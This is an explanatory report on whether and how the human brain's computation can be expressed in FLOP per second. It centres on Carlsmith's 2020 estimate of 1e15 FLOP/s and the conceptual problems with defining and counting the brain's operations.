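# What it means to match the brain's computation, and whether FLOP per second measures it

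## What are FLOP per second, and how is the brain usually given a figure in them?

Floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, measure how fast a computer does arithmetic. Engineers use them to compare chips and supercomputers. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have also used them, or similar units such as "calculations per second", to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. The estimates collected in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* range from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s, where 1e12 means a 1 followed by twelve zeros. Much recent work starts from a figure near the low end, 1e15, which comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

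### The unit

A computer stores a floating-point number as some significant digits and an exponent, much as scientific notation writes 6,170 as 6.17 × 10³. The exponent sets the position of the decimal point, so the point "floats", and a small amount of storage can hold very large and very small numbers. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Working out 2.5 × 4.0 + 1.5 takes two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. Most of the work in a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, consists of multiplying an input by an adjustable number and adding the result to a running total, repeated many billions of times.

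FLOP is an amount and FLOP/s is a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. A machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6e19 FLOP. The distinction matters because an AI system needs compute for two different purposes. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce the system, and running compute is what it takes to operate it afterwards. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, which needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times more. Estimates of the brain in FLOP/s almost always refer to running compute.

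Two complications affect any FLOP/s figure, even for an ordinary chip. One is precision, the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. A 32-bit floating-point number carries about seven decimal digits, while an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs fewer transistors, so a chip can do more of it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) lists the rates of Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip for AI, as 1.8e16 FLOP/s at 4 bits, 4.5e15 at 16 bits and 4e13 at 64 bits. The same chip's figure therefore varies 450-fold depending only on precision.

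Those figures are also peak rates, the FLOP/s a chip can perform when its arithmetic units are never idle. Real programs fall short of the peak, sometimes by very little and sometimes by a lot. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that currently heads the TOP500 list of supercomputers, has a theoretical peak of 2.736e18 FLOP/s. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it reached 2.198e18, about 80 percent of the peak, on the benchmark that decides the ranking. On a second benchmark, which depends more on moving data, it reached 2.2e16, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of the peak, but it was still the highest score on the second benchmark's list.

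### From synapses to a number

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a long fibre that branches towards other neurons. Each branch ends at a synapse, a junction where the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down, making that neuron more or less likely to fire. The typical strength of this push is the synaptic weight. Experience changes these weights, and much of learning probably consists of such changes. Most estimates of the brain's computing power count synaptic events, each of which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

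The usual estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of spikes that reach each synapse per second, and by the number of FLOP a computer would need to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse. With Carlsmith's values, the low end is 1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s and the high end is 1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low | Share of the spread (in powers of ten) |
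|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 | 10 | a quarter |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | a quarter |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 100 | 100 | half |
| Product (FLOP/s) | 1e13 | 1e17 | 10,000 | all |

The number of synapses in the brain is uncertain because they are too small to see without an electron microscope and start to decay shortly after death. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 1e14 to 1e15 in the whole brain.

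Firing rates are more contentious. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average near that rate. The brain's energy supply makes this very hard to believe. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who used the energy a spike requires to estimate that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 on assumptions that all probably understate that energy. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Still, the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to work with 1 to 10 spikes per second, and if 10 were right, the top of the range would rise to 1e18 FLOP/s. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead proposes lowering Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second to 1e13 to 1e14.

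Better instruments could in time settle how many synapses there are and how often spikes reach them, but they could not by themselves settle the FLOP per synaptic event, because that depends on how much of what goes on at a synapse a program has to reproduce. This factor ranges from 1 to 100 and accounts for half of the spread. At one FLOP, the program only adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Higher figures cover more of the biology. Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 FLOP for the way a spike's effect develops over some 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith covers that and then rounds up to 100 as a margin for anything else he might be missing.

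The multiplication also counts no FLOP for a synapse when no spike arrives. That seems reasonable if little happens at the synapse between spikes, but some brain simulations update every synapse at every time-step, whether or not a spike arrives. At one update per millisecond, that makes 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOP per update.

A program must also work out when each neuron fires. This may take as much computation as the synapses do, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of a thousand or more, because a neuron's voltage may need updating far more often than spikes arrive at any one synapse. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary of the same study, allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. This is the same range as before,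 so the rough total doesn't change. He thinks the computation needed for learning plausibly fits within the range too, though he counts it among the larger uncertainties.

Adams (2013), in *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?*, did the same calculation with different inputs. He assumed 1e9 neurons with 1e3 connections each, firing 100 times a second, and 10 FLOP per spike received. The product is 1e15 FLOP/s, in the middle of Carlsmith's range. But the real number of neurons is about 86 times higher, and 100 spikes per second is at least a hundred times higher than Carlsmith's values. Adams assumed far too few connections and far too many spikes, and the two errors cancel. (Adams did warn readers not to take the numbers too seriously.) Agreement between several estimates of this type is therefore not strong evidence that they are right. Carlsmith also points out that many published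 estimates multiply synapses by firing rates, so a flaw in that approach would undermine all of them.

### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the figure. The mechanistic method, which includes the multiplication above, estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's cells and their signals in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. It gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17. The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the FLOP/s the computers use to the whole brain. The limit method combines the brain's power use, roughly 20 watts, with Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This gives an upper limit between 1e19 and 7e21 FLOP/s, depending on how many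 bits an operation has to erase. The communication method, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, uses the brain's capacity to move signals around as evidence of how much it can compute.

He put most weight on the mechanistic method. He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a machine to match the human brain at its tasks, and that there is a less than 10 percent chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. Both conclusions assume that the machine has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. They also assume that it has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy.

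The probabilities are Carlsmith's personal degrees of confidence. He acknowledges that they rest on back-of-the-envelope calculations, that scientists have no consensus on the matter, and that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards lower requirements. The amount that almost certainly suffices is a million times the 1e15 that is probably enough, so quoting only 1e15 leaves out most of the uncertainty.

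Many people quote only the 1e15, or something close to it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, bases its estimate of the computing power needed for the hardest tasks on this figure, then multiplies it by 10 to 100 on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. Shiller, asking how many AI systems with mind-like traits the world's chips could support, takes 1e15 from Carlsmith as the human benchmark. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) also cites Carlsmith's study, but on the computation that may take place in a neuron's branches. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which expresses the computing capacity of civilisations in brain-equivalents, takes 1e16 from other sources and calls it an interpretable reference unit, "not a literal claim" that this many FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind.

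### A count of what?

All of these figures assume that a digital computer could in principle perform the brain's cognitive tasks. A task here is defined by its inputs and outputs, so whether the machine would be conscious while performing it is a separate question. One of Carlsmith's examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. The assumption is widely shared among scientists, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose, among others, have opposed it. If they are right, no number of FLOP/s would be enough. The rest of this report assumes they are wrong.

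When TOP500 lists LineShine at 2.198e18 FLOP/s, it means that the machine's circuits add and multiply that many pairs of floating-point numbers each second. A brain performs no floating-point operations, so the 1e15 FLOP/s attributed to it cannot be a count of them. Shiller points out before adopting the 1e15 that brains do not use floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for them involves a rough translation. When a spike arrives at a synapse, chemicals cross a gap and a voltage shifts, with no digits or exponent involved. The "one FLOP" in the multiplication is what a computer would do to imitate that shift. Carlsmith says explicitly that his estimates do not depend on the brain performing anything analogous to a FLOP.

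## What could "the FLOP per second of the brain" mean?

People who quote a figure such as 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain rarely say what it describes. When Carlsmith began his study for Coefficient Giving, he thought there might be an agreed meaning he hadn't come across, but he came to think this unlikely. He found people using the same name for several similar concepts, which are easy to confuse but each need their own evidence.

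### Enough bricks and the fewest bricks

Carlsmith explains the difficulty with an analogy. Suppose a town wants to build a bridge over its river, wonders whether it has enough bricks, and has only one existing bridge to compare with. If that bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, the town knows that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do, because the old bridge may use more than it needs. If the old bridge is made of steel, an engineer can still try to work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel. But the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no answer until someone says more about what they want to know.

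Here, "sufficient compute" means an amount of computing power that is enough to do the brain's job, and "minimum compute" means the smallest amount with which any program could do it. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is an estimate of sufficient compute. If he is right, the minimum is 1e15 FLOP/s or lower, and a machine with a thousandth of that might still be enough.

A program can perform far more FLOP than its task requires. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time performs 999 additions. Watching it run shows that 999 FLOP are enough, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer with one addition, one multiplication and one division, so the minimum is at most three.

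Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, expected the gap to be much smaller for the brain as a whole. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), he argues that people can do so many things, with so many different inputs, that the brain's method is probably close to the best possible for at least one of them. He compares the brain to a 1960s computer, because he thinks many of the algorithms such a computer ran, such as those for sorting lists, were already close to optimal. He also gives the example of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Trying every combination of true and false values takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables, which is over a million steps for 20 variables. Cleverer methods are far faster on many formulas, but computer scientists broadly agree that no method is far faster on all of them.

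If Christiano is right, the minimum can't be far below what the brain uses. But the argument requires a single task that occupies a large part of the brain and for which the brain's method is within a factor of 10 or 100 of the optimum. Christiano's examples are all from computers, and Carlsmith did not investigate whether the brain has such a task. So it is still unclear how low the minimum could be, and a later section discusses this.

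### What a task has to specify

Carlsmith looks for a number F such that a computer with F FLOP/s could perform any task the human brain can. How clear this definition is depends on how clearly "task" is defined. Carlsmith's examples include a time limit and a standard of quality as well as inputs and outputs. One is to read a randomly selected paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, write a review about as good as an average reviewer's. Another is to read new problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, and, within six hours, write answers that earn a perfect score.

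The time limit matters because FLOP/s is a rate. Suppose a program solves the Putnam problems by running at 1e15 FLOP/s for the full six hours, using about 2.2e19 FLOP in total. If the rules allowed a week, a machine 28 times slower could run the same program and still finish in time. The FLOP/s a task requires therefore depends on the deadline, which is usually set to the time a person would take.

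Quality is harder to define, because a program can do well on average and still fail on the inputs that matter most. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, gave Carlsmith the example of a retina model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. According to the full notes to the Open Philanthropy study, Baccus said this error might barely affect the correlation between the model's output and the retina's, although it would matter a great deal to an animal that made it.

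Breadth matters even more, because a machine is likely to need more computing power as the list of tasks grows and the range of inputs for each widens. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any person and uses a tiny fraction of 1e15 FLOP/s, but nobody would say that it matches the brain. Many tasks also require a body, and for these Carlsmith counts only the brain's share of the work.

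Carlsmith assumes that enough FLOP/s for one ordinary brain is roughly enough for any other. The differences he cites are small next to a 10,000-fold range of estimates. The number of neurons varies by 10 to 50 percent within a species, and normal human brains vary in size by up to a factor of two. To match any one person, the computer needs enough FLOP/s for the most demanding individual, not for everyone combined. If Einstein's physics takes x FLOP/s and Toni Morrison's novels take y, F has to be at least the larger of x and y, but it doesn't have to reach x + y. Carlsmith does not require a "superbrain" that is ready to do every task as well as the best human at it.

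Matching a whole profession can take much more computation than matching one member, because the members work at the same time. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to do one accountant's job, replacing a million accountants who all work at once would take up to 1e21 FLOP/s. But 1e15 FLOP/s may be enough to do *any* accountant's job, one at a time. A claim that a computer "matches human accountants" could mean either, and the two differ by a factor of up to a million.

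### Task performance and nothing else

The simplest concept is the minimum FLOP/s with which any program could perform the brain's tasks, even if the program works nothing like a brain. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made two of the best-known early estimates, seem to have meant something like this. Moravec wrote that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". Kurzweil proposed that when two methods give the same result, the less efficient one should count as using only as much computation as the more efficient one.

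Carlsmith asks five questions about every concept. Does it identify a single number of FLOP/s? Does it avoid highly arbitrary choices? Can we learn anything about it from existing estimates for the brain? Does it help predict when AI will perform human tasks? Does it pass Christiano's one-FLOP-per-FLOP test, which requires that the same definition, applied to an ordinary chip, give the FLOP/s that the chip performs? For Nvidia's V100, an AI chip that was current when Carlsmith wrote, the definition should give about 1e14 FLOP/s.

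Defining the brain's FLOP/s as the minimum compute needed for its tasks does well on the first two questions. Once the tasks are fixed, there is a single answer, even if nobody knows it, and nothing else has to be chosen. But this definition fails the one-FLOP-per-FLOP test. If a V100 performs 1e14 FLOP/s running a badly written program, and a better program could do the same work with a hundredth of that, the definition would give 1e12 FLOP/s for the V100.

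Existing estimates are only indirect evidence about this concept, because they address how many FLOP/s are enough, while the minimum depends on how efficient programs can become. The minimum is also of limited use for forecasting. No machine will do a task before the minimum FLOP/s is available, but it could still take a long time after that. Carlsmith compares this to knowing that superintelligent aliens could do the task on our computers, which is very little evidence about when human programmers will.

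### Requiring the program to resemble a brain

We can avoid the question of how efficient programs could become by considering only programs that work somewhat as the brain does. Carlsmith calls this requirement a brain-likeness constraint. It makes neuroscience more directly relevant, because facts about neurons and synapses then help determine which programs qualify. However, it is hard to decide how closely a program must resemble the brain.

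The phrase "the FLOP/s needed to simulate the brain" doesn't specify how much detail the simulation must include. Presumably it need not include every molecule. But suppose a program divides its work between two halves in the same way as the brain's two hemispheres, and does everything inside each half by the most efficient method possible, however unlike a brain. If this counts as a simulation, the FLOP/s it needs again depends on the unknown limits of efficient programming. If it doesn't count, we need a criterion that rules it out. Requiring the simulation to be "reasonably brain-like" is also too vague, which Carlsmith illustrates by asking whether birds are reasonably plane-like.

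It is possible just to draw a line, and Carlsmith does so himself in order to give some probabilities. He considers models with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as its biological counterpart, and estimates the fewest FLOP/s with which such a model could perform the brain's tasks:

| Minimum FLOP/s for a model with every neuron and synapse | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
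|---|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | 15% | 15% |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | 30% | 45% |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | 30% | 75% |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | 20% | 95% |
| Above 1e21 | 5% | 100% |

With the constraint, these numbers give a 45 percent chance that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough. Without it, Carlsmith puts the chance above 50 percent. The chance is higher without the constraint because ruling out programs can raise the minimum but never lower it. The small size of the difference may not mean much, because Carlsmith says his probabilities kept shifting, and 1e15 was sometimes above his median and sometimes below it. He also thinks it very plausible that modelling every neuron and synapse is overkill, and he calls his own constraint somewhat arbitrary and ill-specified.

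### Why "the brain's algorithm" does not give one number

A less arbitrary constraint might be to require the program to run the same algorithm as the brain. This idea draws on the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level is what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level is how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level is how physical parts carry out those steps.

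The problem in working out a sentence's grammar is to get from a string of words to a structure that shows which words belong together. One algorithm builds a syntax tree, a branching diagram of the sentence, word by word. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) uses as an example the further question of how a circuit of neurons could represent such a tree, or how a programmer could write efficient code for the task.

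Marr's levels are useful partly because they can be independent of each other. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies them to artificial networks as well as brains and argues that each level provides understanding that the others don't. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) treats the same independence as a shortcoming, because results at one level do not limit the possibilities at another. This matters for estimates of computing power because knowing exactly what task the brain performs does not reveal its algorithm. Two algorithms for the same task can require very different amounts of computation, as the two ways of adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 do.

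Carlsmith argues that we can't simply ask how many FLOP/s it would take to reproduce the brain's algorithmic level, because a physical system has many algorithmic levels. He gives the example of someone playing the video game Donkey Kong on a MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor that engineers understand completely. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form circuits that add single bits, and these circuits form an arithmetic unit, which is one part of the processor's overall design. A program that plays Donkey Kong "the way the 6502 does it" might have to reproduce every transistor, or only the gates, or it might be free to use a different circuit for addition. A full description of how the chip runs the game includes all of these levels, and reproducing each one would take a different number of FLOP/s.

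Choosing the lowest level doesn't solve the problem. For a V100, this might be the level of transistors, and simulating every transistor would take far more than the 1e14 FLOP/s that the chip performs. In the brain, the lowest level is unclear, since nobody can say whether ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, are above it or below it. Choosing the highest level can give too low a number. If a V100 works inefficiently, a program that keeps only the chip's broad design could do the same work with fewer FLOP/s than the chip performs.

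The number of levels also depends on the framework. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, splits Marr's implementation level into three: the system's internal causal structure, the functions of the living organism, and the organism's interaction with its environment.

Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith a constraint that does not require choosing a level. Every state of the program must correspond to a state of the brain, and every step between states must mirror a step in the brain. This rules out the program that copies only the division between hemispheres, because its efficient shortcuts would pass through states with no counterpart in the brain. But a computer's circuits also pass through such states when they multiply two numbers. Allowing this means treating multiplication as a single basic step, which requires a rule for which operations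 count as basic. The constraint must also specify how accurate the correspondence has to be, and Carlsmith suspects that it would require too much accuracy to pass the one-FLOP-per-FLOP test. Even so, he thinks something along these lines might work.

### Is any description of the brain's computation privileged?

Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted doubt that there is a "brain's algorithm" to find. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019), Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, does not believe that any description of the brain's computations is privileged. Many models could reproduce different kinds of behaviour, each within some margin of error and in some circumstances. Which biological details a model needs depends on which input-output relationship it should reproduce and how it should produce the outputs.

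Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo, similarly holds in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019) that all models are wrong to some extent and that none has the one correct level of detail. A modeller can instead specify a set of functions and how closely the model should match human behaviour and data from real brains. Eliasmith builds large brain models, including Spaun, which has about 6.5 million simulated neurons and performs tasks in perception, pattern recognition and motor control. He thinks that neurons modelled in roughly the detail he uses would be enough for a whole brain, so he can still make an estimate as long as he says what it is for.

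Philosophers and computer scientists have also pointed out that a physical system can fit several computational descriptions. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) calls this interpretational ambiguity. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) traces it to the way an observer translates physical quantities into the variables of a computation. Engineers fix that translation when they design a computer, but nobody did so for the brain.

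The classic argument on the other side is Zenon Pylyshyn's, in *Computation and cognition* (1980), that there is a principled boundary between the mind's algorithms and the fixed machinery that runs them, and that experiments can find it. A function belongs to the fixed machinery, which he called the functional architecture, if a person's goals and beliefs cannot influence it. Many optical illusions seem to meet this condition. For example, knowing that two lines are equally long does not make them look equal. As LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* explains, the functional architecture supplies the primitive operations from which algorithms are built. If psychologists could identify these operations, "the brain's algorithm" would have a definite lowest level.

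Psychologists have not agreed on what the primitive operations are. The textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* devotes a chapter, *Cognitive Architectures*, to the variety of architectures they have proposed, and Pylyshyn argued that many models of his time wrongly treated functions that beliefs and goals can influence as part of the architecture. Even if psychologists agreed on the operations, that would not settle how many FLOP each one takes. A primitive operation in Pylyshyn's sense might be something like retrieving an item from memory, and a programmer could implement that with ten FLOP or ten million.

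Ma and Kanai (2026) make a newer argument in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, as part of a theory of consciousness. They accept that labels are arbitrary, so an observer can read the same series of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock-market prices. But whether a voltage makes a transistor switch doesn't depend on the observer. They argue that once researchers have decided what belongs to the system, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider, the system's own responses determine the right level of detail. One way to find it is to look for the level at which setting the system's state gives the most information about its next state. Anyone who applies the same criterion to the same system should in principle find the same level.

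This is a good reply to the claim that computation depends entirely on the observer, but it does much less to support a single FLOP/s figure. Ma and Kanai concede that researchers have to choose the variables, such as firing rates or membrane voltages, although experiments can show that a choice was wrong. They also concede that different criteria can select different levels in the same system. They compare a computing system to the heart, which is both a pump and an endocrine organ, and neither description is an observer's invention. But if several descriptions are correct, there is no single number, because each description has its own FLOP/s requirement. There is also no obvious reason why the level these criteria select in a V100 would be the one at which it performs 1e14 FLOP/s.

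### Requiring that someone could build it

Another restriction, which Carlsmith calls a findability constraint, concerns how the program could be created. The number might be the FLOP/s of the first system that humans build to do the brain's tasks, or of a system they could build with a given amount of data and resources. It might also be the FLOP/s of a system that a particular kind of training would produce, an evolution-like search would find, or an engineer "as good as evolution" could design.

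Carlsmith prefers the FLOP per second used by the first system that humans build to perform these tasks, since this number matters most for predicting when AI will perform them. The most relevant evidence comes from AI systems that already do part of the brain's work, such as recognising images. Synapse counts and the physical limits on computation are less relevant.

However, such a number depends on which training methods people discover, how much data they have and how much they are willing to spend, as well as on the brain. The first systems that two research communities build to match the same brain could therefore need very different numbers of FLOP/s. There is also little expert opinion or evidence on the versions based on evolution, because neuroscientists do not normally think about hypothetical repeats of evolution.

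### Treating the brain as a computer with a rating

The remaining concepts rate the brain's performance with a number, as is done for computers. Leo and Pablo (2021), in a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, define the brain's computational power as the number of operations a typical adult brain performs per unit of time. Decades earlier, in *Brain limits*, Ralph Merkle also compared the brain to a computer, but he thought that neither of the usual computer ratings, millions of instructions or of floating-point operations per second, was quite appropriate for the brain. He suggested counting synapse operations or measuring how far nerve impulses travel instead.

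Counting the brain's operations requires first deciding what counts as one, which is the subject of the next section. Even with an agreed unit, a count of synapse operations can't be translated into hardware requirements until someone estimates how many FLOP it takes to replace each operation and judges whether a machine that replaced them all would perform the brain's tasks. Those steps are the mechanistic method again, and they raise the same questions about how closely the machine has to resemble a brain. Carlsmith thinks the question of how many FLOP/s the brain literally performs also leads back to this method. An incoming spike might amount to an addition when it shifts a neuron's voltage, but other processes do not correspond to single steps of arithmetic, and a program might need many FLOP to capture each one.

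He finds one idea in this group more promising, which he calls the usefulness limit. If an unfamiliar computer does not use floating-point operations and runs software of unknown quality, the minimum FLOP/s for its current tasks would be a poor measure of its capacity, because its programmer may have wasted most of it. The usefulness limit avoids this problem by considering every useful task that a perfectly skilled programmer could make the computer perform. It is the smallest number of FLOP/s that would be enough for each of those tasks.

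This definition gives the right answer for a V100, about 1e14 FLOP/s. No programmer can get more than that out of the chip by using it as its designers intended, and some task presumably requires all of it. The definition also fits what people usually want to know about a computer's capacity, which is whether it could handle a job that takes, say, 1e17 FLOP/s.

The table applies four of the five tests to the main concepts. Carlsmith does not grade every concept on every test, so some entries are inferences from his discussion.

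| Concept | Single answer? | Free of arbitrary choices? | Returns 1e14 for a V100? | Useful for forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for the brain's tasks | Yes, once the tasks are fixed | Mostly | No, too low if the chip's program is wasteful | Indirectly |
| Minimum for a brain-like program | Only for a precise constraint | No | Usually not, can be too high or too low | Little, since AI need not be brain-like |
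| First system humans build | Yes, but known only afterwards | Mostly | Not applicable, since it doesn't measure the brain's capacity | Very |
| Operations per second | No, depends on the unit | No | Only if the unit is a FLOP | Not until converted to FLOP |
| Usefulness limit | Only once "programming" is defined | Depends on that definition | Yes | Indirectly |

The hard part is defining what it would mean to program a brain. It might mean only teaching a person through speech, reading and other ordinary experience, so the brain's own ways of learning would limit what the programmer could achieve. Or it might include changing synapses and other parts of the brain directly, but then the definition would need a rule against rebuilding the brain as a different device. Carlsmith thinks he could state such a rule reasonably precisely, but he has not tried.

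Even with such a rule, the usefulness limit would cover tasks far harder than anything people do now, because nobody's brain has had a perfect programmer. Carlsmith accepts this and thinks a measure of capacity should reflect the limits of the hardware, not the shortcomings of whatever runs on it. But even if the usefulness limit is the right measure of the brain's capacity, it could greatly overstate the computation a machine needs to do what people do.

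## Can the brain's operations simply be counted?

To count operations, one must first define an operation. In computer science, an operation is a step from inputs to an output that the analyst treats as basic, ignoring whatever happens inside it. A FLOP is basic for someone who programs a neural network. It isn't basic for the engineer who designs the chip, because a circuit that multiplies two floating-point numbers typically contains thousands of logic gates, each of which combines a few bits into one. The programmer can correctly count a multiplication as one operation while the engineer correctly counts it as thousands.

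Nobody has agreed on a unit for counting the brain's operations, whereas chip manufacturers and their customers agree on one for chips. Carlsmith warns that "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it." Counting is still attractive because it seems to avoid harder questions. Shiller considers measuring a population of AI minds by the number of basic computations they perform, which would avoid having to decide where one mind ends and the next begins, but he adds that we would need some sense of what the numbers mean.

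### One brain, many counts

The usual figures for synapses and firing rates give 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second. But each ion channel in a neuron's membrane also takes an input, such as a voltage or a chemical, and produces an output, open or closed. Each opening or closing fits the definition of an operation as well as a synaptic event does, and Carlsmith notes that the brain performs many more of them per second.

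Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, includes earlier estimates based on still smaller parts. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued that proteins inside neurons process information too, so the brain might have as many computing elements as it has protein molecules, about 1e17. The roadmap lists his estimate as 1e23 FLOP/s, or a million FLOP/s per protein. It also lists 1e28 FLOP/s from Tuszynski (2006), who counted the building blocks of microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, and assumed that each could switch state within nanoseconds. That estimate is ten trillion times the highest count of synaptic events.

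Sandberg and Bostrom's own table gives the FLOP/s a computer would need to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. Emulating a brain means reproducing its internal steps as well as its outputs. For each level, they multiply the number of parts the program must track by the FLOP needed to update each part once and by the number of updates per second.

| Level of detail | Parts tracked | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
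|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 1e13 connections | 1 | 1e2 | 1e15 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 1e15 connections | 10 | 1e3 | 1e18 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 1e15 compartments | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 1e18 | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e25 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 1e19 | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e26 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e20 | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e27 |
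| Locations of protein complexes | 1e21 | 1e3 | 1e6 | 1e30 |
| Single molecules | 1e25 | 1e3 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

(The factors for spiking neurons actually multiply to 1e19, but the roadmap prints 1e18.)

The estimate in the bottom row is 28 powers of ten higher than the one in the top row. Tracking more parts accounts for 12 of these powers, and doing more arithmetic per part accounts for three. The other 13 come from dividing each second into shorter steps, although the brain does the same things in that second. According to AI Impacts, the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap found the levels at 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 most plausible, but the highest of these is still ten million times the lowest.

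The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* works through two scenarios towards the simpler end of this table. In the simpler one, each neuron is "leaky integrate-and-fire", meaning that it adds up incoming current, gradually loses some of its charge, and fires and resets when its voltage reaches a threshold. In the more complex one, each neuron has five compartments with separate voltages. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how sodium and potassium channels open and close. The synapses in this scenario also weaken with repeated use and then recover.

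A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, so 86 billion of them would take roughly 3e14 to 3e15 FLOP/s. A common figure for one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment is 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, so 86 billion neurons with five compartments each would take about 5e17 FLOP/s. These estimates exclude synapses, which can require more computation than the neurons. Updating 1e14 to 1e15 synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, a typical interval, takes 1e18 to 1e19 updates per second. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that a human-scale simulation would take about 1e19 FLOP/s in total, ten thousand times Carlsmith's 1e15.

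Much of that computation comes from updating every synapse at every step. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that updating a synapse only when a spike arrives would cut the computation at least a hundredfold, though this would help less in a dense network with many spikes. So even at a given level of detail, the same model of the same brain can have two very different FLOP/s figures. Neither scenario is an upper limit, because both leave out long-term changes to synapses, without which the emulated person could not form new memories, and because a more realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

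### Counting a machine whose design is known

We can check this way of counting on a machine whose computation we already understand. The MOS 6502, the processor in the Donkey Kong example, runs at about a million clock cycles per second, and the standard simulation of it tracks 3,510 transistors. Even if the simulation needs only one operation per transistor per cycle, it must perform 3.5e9 operations per second to keep pace with the chip. But the 6502 takes at least two cycles to carry out an instruction such as adding two numbers, so it carries out at most 5e5 instructions per second. The simulation therefore needs at least 7,000 operations for every instruction the chip carries out. The chip also performs no FLOP in the literal sense, because it has no floating-point circuits.

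The error is larger for a modern chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 21 billion transistors and runs at about 1.5 billion cycles per second. At one operation per transistor per cycle, simulating it takes about 3e19 operations per second. That is 300,000 times the 1e14 FLOP/s the chip performs. Someone who mistook 3e19 for the chip's speed would conclude that a V100 was more than ten times as fast as LineShine, the top-ranked supercomputer.

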